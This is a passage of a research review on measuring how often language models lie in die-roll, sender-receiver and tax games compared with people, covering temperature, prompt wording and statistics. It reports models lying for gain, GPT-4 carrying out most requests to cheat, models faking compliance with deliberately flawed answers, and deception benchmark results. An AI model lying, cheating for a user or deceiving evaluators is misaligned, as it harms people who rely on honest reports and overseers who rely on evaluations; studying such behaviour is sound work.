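The last column gives the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount the answers in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For the first model, 15% of the claims would have to fall by one franc to match the people's, so its distance is 0.15. If a lie counts as 1 and the truth as 0, the distance is the difference between the two lying rates.

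The first two models lie as often as people do, but the second tells only small lies. The first model's answers vary slightly more than people's, yet it never tells a partial lie. Two sets of answers can therefore have the same lying rate and a similar spread but contain different kinds of lies.

Reports also vary because the die rolls vary. The Zurich students' claims had a standard deviation of about 1.54 francs, while honest reports of a fair die would have one of 1.71. A model that received each roll equally often and always told the truth would therefore show more spread than the students, even though its honesty never varied. A fair comparison has to use reports of the same roll, which is possible for people only if the experimenter secretly knows what they rolled.

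### Evidence of a gap

The chatbots' answers varied little in the 2024 study by Mei and colleagues, an early sign that model answers vary less than human answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) summarizes the same study as finding that GPT-4's behaviour was largely indistinguishable from people's, though more altruistic and cooperative. Both descriptions can be right, because one answer can look human even if the model gives the same answer the next 99 times.

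Some similarity measures even give higher scores to models whose answers vary less than people's do. Suppose that 60% of people tell the truth in a game and 40% lie, and that a test scores each answer by the share of people who gave it. A model that always told the truth would score 60%, while one that reproduced the human distribution exactly would average only 52%, because 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, use a classification with a similar weakness. They asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology about risk, money and probability, none involving lying. They collected 100 responses to each question at a temperature of 0.5 and treated each response as a separate participant. They classed each response as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most common among people), or neither. A model that always gives the most common irrational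 answer therefore counts as 100% human-like, even if many people answer differently.

In 52 of the 64 combinations of model and question for the four largest current models in the study, all 100 responses fell into one category. That count somewhat overstates the uniformity, since one category can contain several different answers.

One question offers a choice between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000, then a choice between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 responses, while Llama 3 70B took the safe option in both choices in all 100. Pooling the four models would give a "population" in which 75% answer as most people do, but all the variation would come from the choice of models.

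Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, compared graded choices. Their main task was an auction in which the participant is the seller and sets a reserve price, the lowest price at which the item can sell, in each of 60 rounds. For each of three models, they created 40 agents with the gender, race, age and academic background of real participants. These are the reserve prices, on a scale from 0 to 100:

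| | Average | Standard deviation | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 80 |

The human standard deviation is two to three times the models', but not all of that variation is random. People asked for higher prices when there were more bidders, averaging nearly 40 with ten bidders, whereas the models' prices levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four. The human standard deviation also combines differences between people with changes in each person's prices over time.

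Feng and colleagues measured how much each participant varied by calculating the entropy of their prices. Entropy is 0 bits for someone who always sets the same price, 1 bit for someone who uses two prices equally often, and 2 bits for someone who uses four equally often. About three quarters of the people exceeded 2 bits, but the model agents rarely exceeded 1.2. The typical agent therefore varied less than the typical individual person, as well as less than the whole group.

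Zhang and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, running 11 models through nine experiments on business decisions such as ordering stock and bidding in auctions. They simulated as many participants as the human studies had. The models often reproduced the direction of an effect, and one of the best, Qwen 2.5 72B, replicated seven of the nine experiments. But for all 11 models, the distributions of answers differed substantially from the human ones.

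The researchers looked for the source of the mismatch in Llama 3.3 70B. In four experiments, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the Wasserstein distance. In one of these, participants chose how many units to order when demand could be anything from 1 to 300. People's orders covered a wide range, while those of the stronger models clustered on a few values. In two other experiments, the mismatch came mainly from a wrong average rather than low variance.

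The models in all three studies date from early 2025 or earlier. The newer models Foster tested also gave very uniform answers when they reasoned first, although people mostly agree on one of the choices in his game too.

### A game with graded lies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks in which nobody can lie. The exception is a forecasting game that Özer, Zheng and Chen designed for people and that Zhang and colleagues gave to models. A manufacturer sees a private demand forecast and reports it, truthfully or not, to a supplier, who decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer earns money on every unit sold and pays nothing for unused capacity, so it has a reason to exaggerate. People's reports still tend to rise with their true forecasts.

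For each model, 40 simulated manufacturers played 30 rounds. When the true forecast rose by one unit, the report rose by an average of 0.99 units for Qwen 2.5 32B, 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.39 for GPT-4. This slope is not a lying rate, because a manufacturer that added 50 to every forecast would lie every time and still have a slope of 1. A slope of 0.39 could mean that GPT-4 exaggerated low forecasts more than high ones, or that its reports were only weakly related to the true forecasts.

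Qwen 2.5 72B's reports stayed close to the true forecasts. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, gave widely scattered reports, with very different reports for similar forecasts. Yet its reports were closer to the human ones than GPT-4's were, with a Wasserstein distance of 22.7 compared with 39.9. The calculation leaves out the forecasts behind the reports, so, as with the dice, scattered reports can match the human spread even if they have little to do with the truth.

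The distances may also be unreliable, because the study's appendix gives Llama 3.3 70B a distance of 30.7 in one table and between 13 and 17 in another. Neither the slopes nor the distances show whether any model lies partially, as some of the Zurich students seem to have done. To find out, a researcher would need to know how often a model tells the exact truth, exaggerates a little or claims the maximum at each level of the forecast.

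### Why models might vary less

Feng and colleagues suggest that model answers vary little because training to minimize prediction error favours likely answers. This explanation is doubtful, because a model that predicts varied text well has to reproduce its variety.

Later training is a more likely cause, and the differences that Kang and colleagues found between base and instruction-tuned models fit this. But Zhang and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their results cannot show what the tuning changed. Giving the base and tuned versions of one model the same lying game at the same temperature would help test this.

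Feng and colleagues also mention low-temperature sampling as a possible explanation, but their results are evidence against it. They ran the main experiments at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and found consistent results at 0, 0.3 and 0.7, so the probabilities must already have been concentrated on a few answers. Low temperature may have mattered more for Bini and colleagues. If an answer depends on a single token and has a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 99% at 0.5.

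Models might also converge because they work out the best answer. This fits the stock-ordering task in Feng and colleagues' study, where the models' orders clustered near the theoretical optimum, but not their auction. Zhang and colleagues give 42 as the best reserve price for one of the two distributions of bids, and the best price for the other is higher still. The models agreed with one another on prices that were too low in theory, averaging between 16 and 23. These were further from the optimum than people's prices, though the models earned slightly more overall.

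The models' reasoning may also make them repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues used a second model to score the written reasoning of Llama 3.3 70B for several habits. The habit most consistently associated with a poor match to people was citing uncertainty to justify the same choice round after round. People tended to react to recent results, even when this was unprofitable. The evidence is correlational and depends on a model's scores, but it suggests that some of the variation in human choices comes from individuals changing their behaviour rather than from differences between people.

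### What the gap implies for the three readings

The gap is good evidence against treating 100 samples as 100 members of the human population, at least in these tasks. It is much weaker evidence against treating them as 100 simulated subjects, because those subjects might all be alike. A hundred truthful answers could come from 100 honest characters, one agent that never lies, or a model with one typical answer and no noise.

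Under the mixed-strategy reading, the model should be compared with one person who answers the same question repeatedly. In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, 71% of participants varied their answers over three repetitions, though they were choosing between lotteries, so the figure may not apply to lying. An agent that lied with 40% probability would vary its answer over three tries 72% of the time, but one that lied with 3% probability would do so only about 9% of the time.

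If low variance extends to lying games, lying rates for a single prompt should usually be close to 0% or 100%. The two-action games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* fit this fairly well, since the five runs usually gave the same result. A rate of 40% pooled across prompts could then match the human rate, and even the human variance, without much variation in the model's answers to any one prompt.

### Attempts to restore human variation

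Personas have not made model answers as varied as human answers. The agents in Feng and colleagues' auction had the backgrounds of 40 real people, but their prices varied much less than those people's. Telling the agents to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests they were cautious by default. Under each instruction, the prices remained tightly clustered. Mixing risk-seeking and risk-averse agents would widen the overall distribution, but the added variation would come from the researcher's choice of mixture.

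Bini and colleagues found that broader roles had little effect. Telling the models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to questions about preferences by about 4 percentage points, and telling them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered it by about the same amount.

Asking a model to explain its reasoning mostly changes its average answer. When Zhang and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to explain its reasoning before answering, its typical answer often moved closer to the human one, but the spread of its answers moved closer to the human spread in only some of the experiments. In one inventory game, for example, the model's average order rose from 7.9 to 9.5 units, while people's average was somewhat below 10.5.

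Showing agents examples of human play worked better. Feng and colleagues gave each agent the first 30 rounds of one person's auction record and had it play the remaining 30. They compared the agent's prices with that person's using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance was about 0.62 without examples, about 0.40 when the agent could use the record as a reference but had to maximize profit, and about 0.31 when it had to copy the person's behaviour. Copying also roughly doubled the entropy of the agents' prices, but the entropy remained below the human level.

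This is an improvement, but the variety came from the 40 records. A program that picked prices at random from each person's first 30 rounds might also come close. The result shows that a model can continue a varied pattern in the prompt, which is useful for simulating those particular people. It is not evidence that the model represents a varied population when the prompt contains no examples.

Zhang and colleagues also widened the distributions by raising the temperature, but the best settings differed between experiments, and finding them required the human data.

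A model's reports may become more varied and still be distributed differently from people's. If a die roll is worth 2 francs, most people should claim either 2 francs or an amount near the maximum. Random variation around the truth would also produce claims of 0 and 1, but such under-reporting was very rare in the experiment Garbarino and colleagues mention. Anyone trying to make a model's reports more varied could therefore count how often it under-reports, since frequent under-reporting would make the added variation unlike human lying.

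## How temperature and wording change the lying rate

Two researchers can give the same lying game to the same model and get different lying rates because one used a higher temperature or phrased the instructions differently. We can calculate the effect of temperature in advance for a simple choice between a lie and the truth. The effect of wording is much harder to predict, so we have to measure it by experiment.

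### Temperature and a choice between two answers

Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and makes each token's probability proportional to the exponential of the result. Suppose the model must answer with one token, A for the truth or B for the lie, and B's score is lower by *d*. The odds of lying, meaning the probability of a lie divided by the probability of the truth, are then e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>. The logarithm of these odds is −*d* at a temperature of 1 and −*d*/*T* at any other temperature, so

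log-odds of lying at *T* = (log-odds of lying at 1) / *T*

A model that lies 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 has odds of lying of 1 to 4. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which gives 1 to 16 and a lying rate of 5.9%. The rate approaches zero as the temperature does. Doubling the temperature from 1 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 1 to 2 and a lying rate of 33%.

| Lying rate at *T* = 1 | *T* near 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 0.7 | *T* = 1.5 | *T* = 2 |
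|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 0% | 5.9% | 12.1% | 28.4% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 0% | 30.8% | 35.9% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| 90% | 100% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 81.2% | 75.0% |

Raising the temperature moves every lying rate towards 50%, and lowering it moves the rate towards 0% or 100%, but no temperature moves a rate across 50%.

This is true of each prompt separately, but an average over several prompts can cross 50%, and temperature can change which of two models has the lower lying rate. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, model C lies 40% of the time on every prompt, while model D lies 70% of the time on half of the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest. D's average is 37.5%, slightly lower than C's. At 0.5, C's lying rate falls to 31% and D's rises to 42%. Near zero, C never lies and D lies on half of the prompts.

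### Why no temperature is the human one

People have no temperature setting, so human experiments don't show which value to use for a model. A temperature of 1 is the best-justified choice because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) illustrates this with a simulated shopping decision, repeated 1,000 times at each temperature from 0 to 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the share of runs in which the model chose Pampers was almost identical to the average probability it assigned to that choice.

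A further argument for using temperature 1 with a base model is that pretraining fitted the probabilities at that temperature to text that people wrote. The argument is much weaker for a chat model, because instruction tuning has changed those probabilities for other purposes.

A researcher could instead look for the temperature at which the model lies as often as people do. If the model lies 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 and people lie 40% of the time, the formula gives a temperature of about 3.4. That is probably too high to use, because the model in the shopping study produced nonsense above 1.8. If people lie 60% of the time, no temperature will match them. A match in one game also might not hold in another, since the best temperature differed between Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

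Many researchers keep the default temperature, which differs between models. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists defaults of 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. If all four had a 40% probability of lying at a temperature of 1, their lying rates at the default settings would be 40%, 36%, 34% and 21%. DeepSeek-V3 would appear to lie about half as often as GPT-4o only because its default temperature is lower.

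Published studies also differ in the temperatures they use. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that gave economic experiments to language models. For OpenAI's models, three of the studies used a temperature of 0 and five used 1. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software engineering, uses 0 for models that allow it and the provider's default for the others, so the models it compares may not all have run at the same temperature.

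### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes there are only two possible answers, but in a die-roll game a player can lie in several ways. Suppose a model reports the true payoff 40% of the time and each of four higher payoffs 15% of the time, for a lying rate of 60%. The truth is still the most likely single answer, so the lying rate falls to 36% at a temperature of 0.5, and near zero the model almost never lies.

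Reasoning causes a bigger problem, because temperature then affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Imagine that a model can begin its reasoning in three ways. The first has a probability of 40% and always leads to a lie. The other two have a probability of 30% each and always lead to the truth. The lying rate is 40% at a temperature of 1, just as it would be for a model that answered immediately, but it responds to temperature in the opposite way:

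| | *T* near 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that answers immediately | 0% | 31% | 40% | 45% |
| Model that reasons first | 100% | 47% | 40% | 37% |

At low temperatures, the model nearly always picks the first opening, because it is more likely than either of the others. Real reasoning contains hundreds or thousands of such choices, so researchers can't work out the lying rate at one temperature from the rate at another and have to run the experiment again.

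### Measurements at several temperatures

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that have measured deception at more than one temperature. In each problem, the model gets a list of who can contact whom and has to say whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In some problems a link is missing, so the correct answer is no. A simpler follow-up question then tests whether the model knows that the link is missing. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to this easier question as the model's belief, so they count it as deceptive behaviour when the model gets the first question wrong and the second one right.

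Wu and colleagues tested OpenAI models at temperatures from 0 to 1 and describe the scores as stable. If the models had answered immediately and each prompt had produced a deceptive answer 20% of the time at temperature 1, the formula would predict a steep fall towards zero as the temperature dropped. The stability could mean that most prompts had one nearly certain answer, or that the models reasoned before answering, so the formula didn't apply. The result is also weak evidence about lying games, since the models had nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score alone cannot distinguish deception from guessing on a hard question.

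Still, varying the temperature could help distinguish between the readings of a lying rate. In the earlier example with ten prompt variants, models A and B both lied 40% of the time. If they answered with a single token, halving the temperature would reduce model A's lying rate to about 31%, while model B's would stay at 40% because its answer to each variant is already certain.

Foster's matching pennies game allows a rough check of the formula, though nobody could lie in it. As the temperature fell from 1.25 to 0.25, the average share of Qwen3.8's less common action fell from 31% to 9%. If every prompt had the same 31% share, the formula would predict a fall to about 2%. The observed fall was smaller, probably because the prompts differed. On prompts where the two options are nearly tied, the answers stay varied even at a low temperature, and a few such prompts can keep the average up.

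Temperature also doesn't seem to explain some of the differences between models and people. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compares seven models with people on three tasks that can lead them to infer connections that don't exist. In one task, all seven models showed a stronger illusion than people at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Four models did so in another task, and five in the remaining one.

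### One sentence about lying

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, directly tested how wording affects lying. They gave 18 models a version of matching pennies in which the model chose A or B and then sent the other player a message in its own words. The other player had not yet chosen, so a false message about the model's choice could help the model win. Each model played 144 times in each condition, at a temperature of 1.

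In one condition, the prompt also contained the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong." This significantly reduced lying in eight of the 18 models. GPT-4 Turbo stopped lying, while Llama 3 70B still lied fairly often.

The sentence gave the models a reason to be honest without changing the rules or payoffs. A similar reminder might also affect people, so this doesn't show that the original lying rates were meaningless. Taylor and Bergen also found that Llama 3 70B lied less when the prompt spelled out what the other player knew. The original prompt didn't specify this, and a model may make different assumptions than a human participant would.

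### Wording in games without lies

Changes that add no moral message can also have large effects. Paraphrasing flipped some of the recommendations in *Think Before You Lie*, and the choices of Foster's models often depended on the order and letters of the options. Other evidence comes from economic games where players choose amounts of money and have nothing to misreport.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) used the 11-20 money request game. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels. Asking for 20 is safe, 19 is the best response to 20, 18 is the best response to 19, and so on. The typical human choice was 17, three steps down from 20.

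The researchers ran eight models 1,000 times each at a temperature of 0.5 and got about the same results at 1. Apart from GPT-3.5, the advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20. The researchers then kept the rules the same but changed the language or told the model to play as a "human" or "rational" player. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in Chinese than in English. GPT-3.5's choices had varied more than people's, but when it was assigned a role, its choices clustered on numbers that people rarely chose.

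Gao and colleagues also changed the rules so that a player who asked for 20 would win the bonus if the other asked for 11. People chose 19 more often in this version, but GPT-4's choices stayed the same. So a change of language, which didn't alter the game, affected GPT-4's choices, but this change to the rules did not. We should expect nearly the reverse from an agent with a stable mixed strategy.

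An even smaller change to the prompt made a difference in the ultimatum game. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten models offer another player a share of a sum of money, with 150 responses per condition at each model's default temperature. One version of the prompt included "Respond as if you are human" near the end. The prompt already opened with almost the same instruction, so the sentence added emphasis but no new information.

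Adding a sentence that repeated the instruction raised the share that Kimi K1.5 offered by an estimated 30 percentage points. Kimi had offered about 6% without it, well below the human average of 19%, and offered well above that average with it. The estimated increase was 21 points for a Claude Opus model (the study calls it Opus 4.1 but lists the identifier of Opus 4.5) and 15 points for GPT-4. Offers from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7 points.

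The answer format also matters. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice in a set of behavioural games, the four models' choices changed significantly in about half of the games. In a lying game, a model might likewise respond differently when it has to type a die roll than when it has to pick one from a list.

None of these three studies shows how much a lying rate would change. But researchers who plan to compare models with people have no good reason to assume that lying is less sensitive to wording than generosity is.

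### Wording and the margin of error

If wording changes the lying rate, the usual margin of error is too small. Suppose a researcher draws 480 samples and finds that 40% are lies. Treating the samples as independent gives a standard error of

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 480) = 2.2 percentage points

Now suppose that the samples came from 12 prompt variants, 40 from each, and that each variant always or never produces a lie. The other 39 samples from each variant then add no information about the average over wordings, so the researcher really has 12 observations. The standard error is

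√(0.4 × 0.6 / 12) = 14 percentage points

A 95% interval would run from roughly 12% to 68% instead of 36% to 44%. Changing the answer to one variant would move the lying rate by more than 8 points.

Real models may fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, *c*, can describe this if we treat the variants as the subjects. With *m* variants and *n* samples from each,

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*] / *m* )

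For 12 variants with 40 samples each, this gives:

| *c* | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 480 |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 10.1 | 23 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 12 |

Even when *c* is only 0.1, and most of the variation still comes from repeated answers to the same prompt, the standard error more than doubles. Drawing a million samples from each variant would only reduce it to 4.5 points, while one sample from each of 480 variants would reduce it to 2.2. A researcher with a fixed number of samples should therefore use more variants rather than more repetitions, although estimating *c* requires at least two samples from some variants.

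Wu and colleagues came close to the many-variants design. They had a model rephrase each of 1,000 questions, and also asked each question in a logically reversed form so that a preference for the word "yes" would cancel out.

The right margin of error also depends on which wordings the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Taylor and Bergen ran 144 trials, three for each of 48 orderings of the prompt. At a 40% lying rate, the standard error would be 4.1 percentage points if all the trials were independent. It would be 7.1 points if the model always answered a given ordering the same way and the 48 orderings were a random sample from many more. But the 48 appear to cover every arrangement of the four payoff statements and the two options. If the researcher only wants the average over these arrangements, differences between them add no error, and the lying rate of a model whose answers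 never varied within an ordering would be known exactly. The effect of describing the game in different sentences would still be unknown.

Comparing two conditions is easier because both can use the same orderings. If an ordering raises the lying rate both with and without the moral reminder, comparing the conditions ordering by ordering removes much of its effect. The estimated difference between two lying rates can therefore be fairly precise even when wording makes each rate very uncertain.

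### Whether one lying rate predicts another

A model's lying rate would be more useful if it predicted how the model behaves in other tests. Shi and colleagues found that rates vary widely between games. Even so, some models might tend to lie more than others.

*SWE-DeceptionBench* tests for what it calls active and passive deception. GPT-5.5 was deceptive in 2.50% of its responses to the active tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 in 3.33%. On the passive tasks, the rates were 44.17% for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude. The active tasks alone would have made the two models look about equally honest.

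*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares how often models fake answers to harmful requests with how often they lie on MASK, a test that elicits a model's beliefs and measures whether it contradicts them under pressure. For each harmful request, the models could refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a deliberately flawed answer. Across the nine models with both scores, the correlation between faking and lying rates was −0.27 (p = 0.49).

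The researchers suggest that the two tests capture different kinds of dishonesty. This is plausible, since a fake answer to a harmful request may protect other people, while a model that lies on MASK is giving in to pressure. But nine models are too few to establish it. The usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation from about −0.79 to 0.48, which includes a strong negative relationship, no relationship and a moderate positive one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine models would detect it only about a quarter of the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 29 models.

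The nine models are also not very independent, because five come from the Qwen family. Similar training could give those five similar scores on both tests, which would make the effective sample even smaller.

Sensitivity to wording makes it harder to find correlations between models' lying rates on different tests. If half of the variation between models on each test comes from lasting differences in honesty, and the other half from how each model happened to respond to that test's wording, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.25. Averaging each model's lying rate over many prompt variants would reduce this problem, so researchers should probably do that before concluding that two kinds of lying are unrelated.

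## Comparing a model's lying rate with human lying rates

Suppose a researcher averages a model's answers over many prompt variants and gets a lying rate of 40%. To say whether that is high or low, the researcher needs a human rate to compare it with. Economists and psychologists have run hundreds of lying games with people, and two large reviews pool the results.

### Pooled results from people

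*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people observed something random, such as a die roll, and were paid according to what they reported. More than 44,000 people in 47 countries took part. On average, they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

That figure measures money, so it isn't directly comparable with a lying rate. If a die roll pays $1 per point, honest reports average $3.50 and the highest possible claim is $6. If players take a quarter of the difference, their average claim is about $4.13. They could reach that average if a quarter of them claimed $6 whatever they rolled, or if most of them exaggerated a little.

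*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) used 565 experiments with 44,050 participants to estimate the share of liars and the extent of their lies. The experiments included sender-receiver, die-roll and coin-flip games, as well as matrix tasks, in which people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10 and report how many grids they solved.

| Game | Share of people who lied | Share of the possible extra gain that people claimed |
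|---|---|---|
| Sender-receiver | 51% | not comparable |
| Die roll | at most 52% | 30% |
| Matrix | 48% | 17% |
| Coin flip | about 30% | 31% |

A model with a 40% lying rate would therefore lie less often than people do in sender-receiver games and more often than in coin-flip games. The coin-flip figure covers only people who saw the losing side and so had a reason to lie. A researcher comparing a model's rate with that figure should leave out the samples in which the model had already won.

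The averages also combine experiments with very different results, ranging from everyone cheating as much as possible to people claiming less than honest players would have. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it lowered the coin-flip rate further. About 77% of the experiments used university or college students, and most took place in the United States or Germany.

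### Why there is no single human rate

Part of the variation comes from how researchers count liars. For die rolls, Gerlach and colleagues estimate lying from how few people report the worst outcome. This method gives a lying rate of about 61% for the Zurich students, while the usual estimator gave 22% or 43%, depending on which payoffs counted as wins. The 61% is an upper bound, because it describes people who rolled the worst outcome and so had the most to gain.

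People also seem to lie less when the experimenter can see the outcome. Across 170 die-roll and matrix experiments, Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was 36 percentage points lower where researchers could track individuals, after allowing for the type of task and the chance of earning the top reward honestly. Observation may not explain the whole difference, because many matrix tasks misled people about the tracking. But *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior* (Le Maux, Masclet and Necker, 2021) cites two studies that directly compared observed and unobserved versions of a game and found less lying in the observed one.

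The closest human benchmark for a model that reads the die roll in its prompt is therefore an observed game, but most of the die-roll results in the reviews come from unobserved games.

Stakes and experience can also change the rate. Le Maux and colleagues had 560 people in France play 20 rounds of an observed game similar to a die roll. People lied less when they could earn 4 to 24 euros per report than when they could earn 1 to 6 euros or 10 to 60 cents. Lying became more common over the 20 rounds at all three levels. A model that answers in a fresh conversation has no earlier rounds, so the fairest comparison is with people's first reports.

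*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which 152 Americans each reported ten die rolls, for 1 to 6 cents per roll. The rolls appeared on a computer screen, so the researchers knew the true results. Only 5% of participants misreported any roll. The human benchmark from die-roll experiments can therefore be 5% or as high as 52%, depending on the experiment.

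The 5% is the share of people who misreported at least one roll, so it shouldn't be compared directly with a model's lying rate per roll. Two of the ten rolls were 6s, which left eight chances to gain from a lie. A model with a 5% chance of lying on each of those eight would tell at least one lie in 34% of its ten-roll runs. That is nearly seven times the participants' rate, but a researcher who mistakenly compared the model's 5% per roll with the participants' 5% per person would find them about equally dishonest.

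### People and models with the same instructions

Köbis and colleagues also compared people and models more directly by giving both the same requests to cheat. They recruited 390 people to write instructions for agents that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each participant wrote one instruction for a person and one for a chatbot, and earned more if the agent reported higher numbers.

The principals then said what they had expected the agent to report for each roll. The researchers used these answers to classify the instructions as requests for honesty, partial cheating or full cheating (reporting a 6 every time). About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating.

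Another 975 people acted as agents and carried out four instructions each. For one of the four, chosen at random, they earned 5 cents for every report that matched the principal's expectations, so an agent who refused to cheat gave up money. GPT-4 carried out the instructions too. The researchers did not tell the people or GPT-4 whether the principal had written for a person or a machine. The difference between people and GPT-4 remained when each received instructions meant for the other.

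According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's statement about the study, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. When the principal asked for honesty, both complied more than 96% of the time.

The study leaves unclear how many samples produced the 93%. Its methods section describes five runs per instruction, but according to a note in the results, GPT-4 ran once. In a follow-up, Köbis and colleagues gave four models the 55 requests for full cheating that principals had written for machines, running each request four times at each model's default temperature. Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of the requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98%.

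These rates come from the median of the four runs, which works much like a majority vote. Honest reports of the ten rolls add up to 35, and ten 6s add up to 60. If at least three runs report all 6s, the median is 60 and the instruction counts as full cheating. A model that cheated fully in 93% of individual runs, whatever the instruction, would be counted as cheating fully on 97% of instructions. Using the median could alone account for most of the difference between GPT-4's two results, although the sets of instructions also differed.

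If two runs are honest and two report all 6s, the median is 47.5, so the instruction counts as partial cheating even though no run cheated partially.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Principals earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income, which was subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. When the principal wanted to declare nothing, Köbis and colleagues found these responses:

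| Income declared | Human agents | Machine agents |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 35% | 35% |
| Some of it | 39% | 4% |
| None of it | 26% | 61% |

Machines were more than twice as likely as people to do exactly what the principal wanted. But if any false declaration counts as a lie, people and machines both lied 65% of the time. The difference was that most of the people who lied declared part of the income. The study is therefore good evidence about obedience, but its result for lying depends on the task and the definition of a lie.

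This study also measures something different from the Zurich experiment, because its agents lie when somebody else asks them to, whereas people in Zurich decided whether to lie for their own benefit. A model could follow nearly every such request and still report its own die rolls honestly when nobody asks it to cheat. The four models also date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since replaced them, so the rates may not hold for current models.

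### What the three readings make of the difference

On the population reading, GPT-4 represents a group in which 93% of agents would carry out a request to cheat, and the American participants are a group in which about 42% would. Someone who holds this view has to explain why a model trained on people's writing represents such an obedient group. One obvious possible explanation is instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask.

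On the mixed-strategy reading, GPT-4 is one agent that complies with 93% probability. The human figure is an average over many people, some of whom may always refuse. If the mixed-strategy reading is right, repeating any one instruction many times should produce full cheating in roughly 93% of runs.

On the noise reading, compliance is GPT-4's typical answer and most of the exceptions are accidents of sampling, so it makes sense to take the median of four runs. Llama's 79% would then mean that Llama typically complies with about four fifths of the instructions and typically doesn't comply with the rest.

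The published rates aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right, because they average over instructions written by many different people. Comparing the separate runs of each instruction would help. But whichever explanation is right, someone who gave these die-roll instructions to GPT-4 would have got full cheating more than twice as often as someone who gave them to a person.

### A number that the model never wrote down

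Köbis and colleagues could check every report because they had told the agents what the die had shown. It is much harder to say what counts as a lie if the model has to invent the outcome itself. Hugh-Jones, who tested the correction for small groups, ran an informal experiment of this kind with ChatGPT.

He told GPT-3.5 Turbo to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and not to reveal it yet. In the next message, he asked for the number, in some versions after promising to donate $5 or $50 to charity if it was even. He ran each version 40 times and reset the chat every time.

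The answer was always 7 without a donation and always even with either donation. GPT-4o behaved the same way but chose 2 less often. When Hugh-Jones offered the money to the model itself, many of GPT-3.5's replies included a statement that it couldn't accept donations, but the numbers were still even.

Hugh-Jones concluded that the model always lied when a donation depended on the answer, but he also questioned whether this was lying. The first message produced no number in the conversation, so the model may have had nothing to misreport, in which case "confabulation" might be a better word.

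The reason to call the answer a lie is that the donation clearly changed it. A person who had thought of 7 and said 8 to trigger a donation would be lying. But when the model answers 8, it contradicts nothing in the conversation. If the false statement is instead the model's claim to have had a number in mind, that claim is just as false when it answers 7, so the lying rate would be 100% even without a donation.

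Hugh-Jones tried to commit the model to a number by first asking whether it was greater than six. The model almost always said yes. He then offered the donation, and 77 of 80 final answers were still even, but the model now tended to choose 8 instead of 2 or 4. An 8 fits the earlier reply and also earns the donation. This closely resembles Shanahan and colleagues' game of 20 questions.

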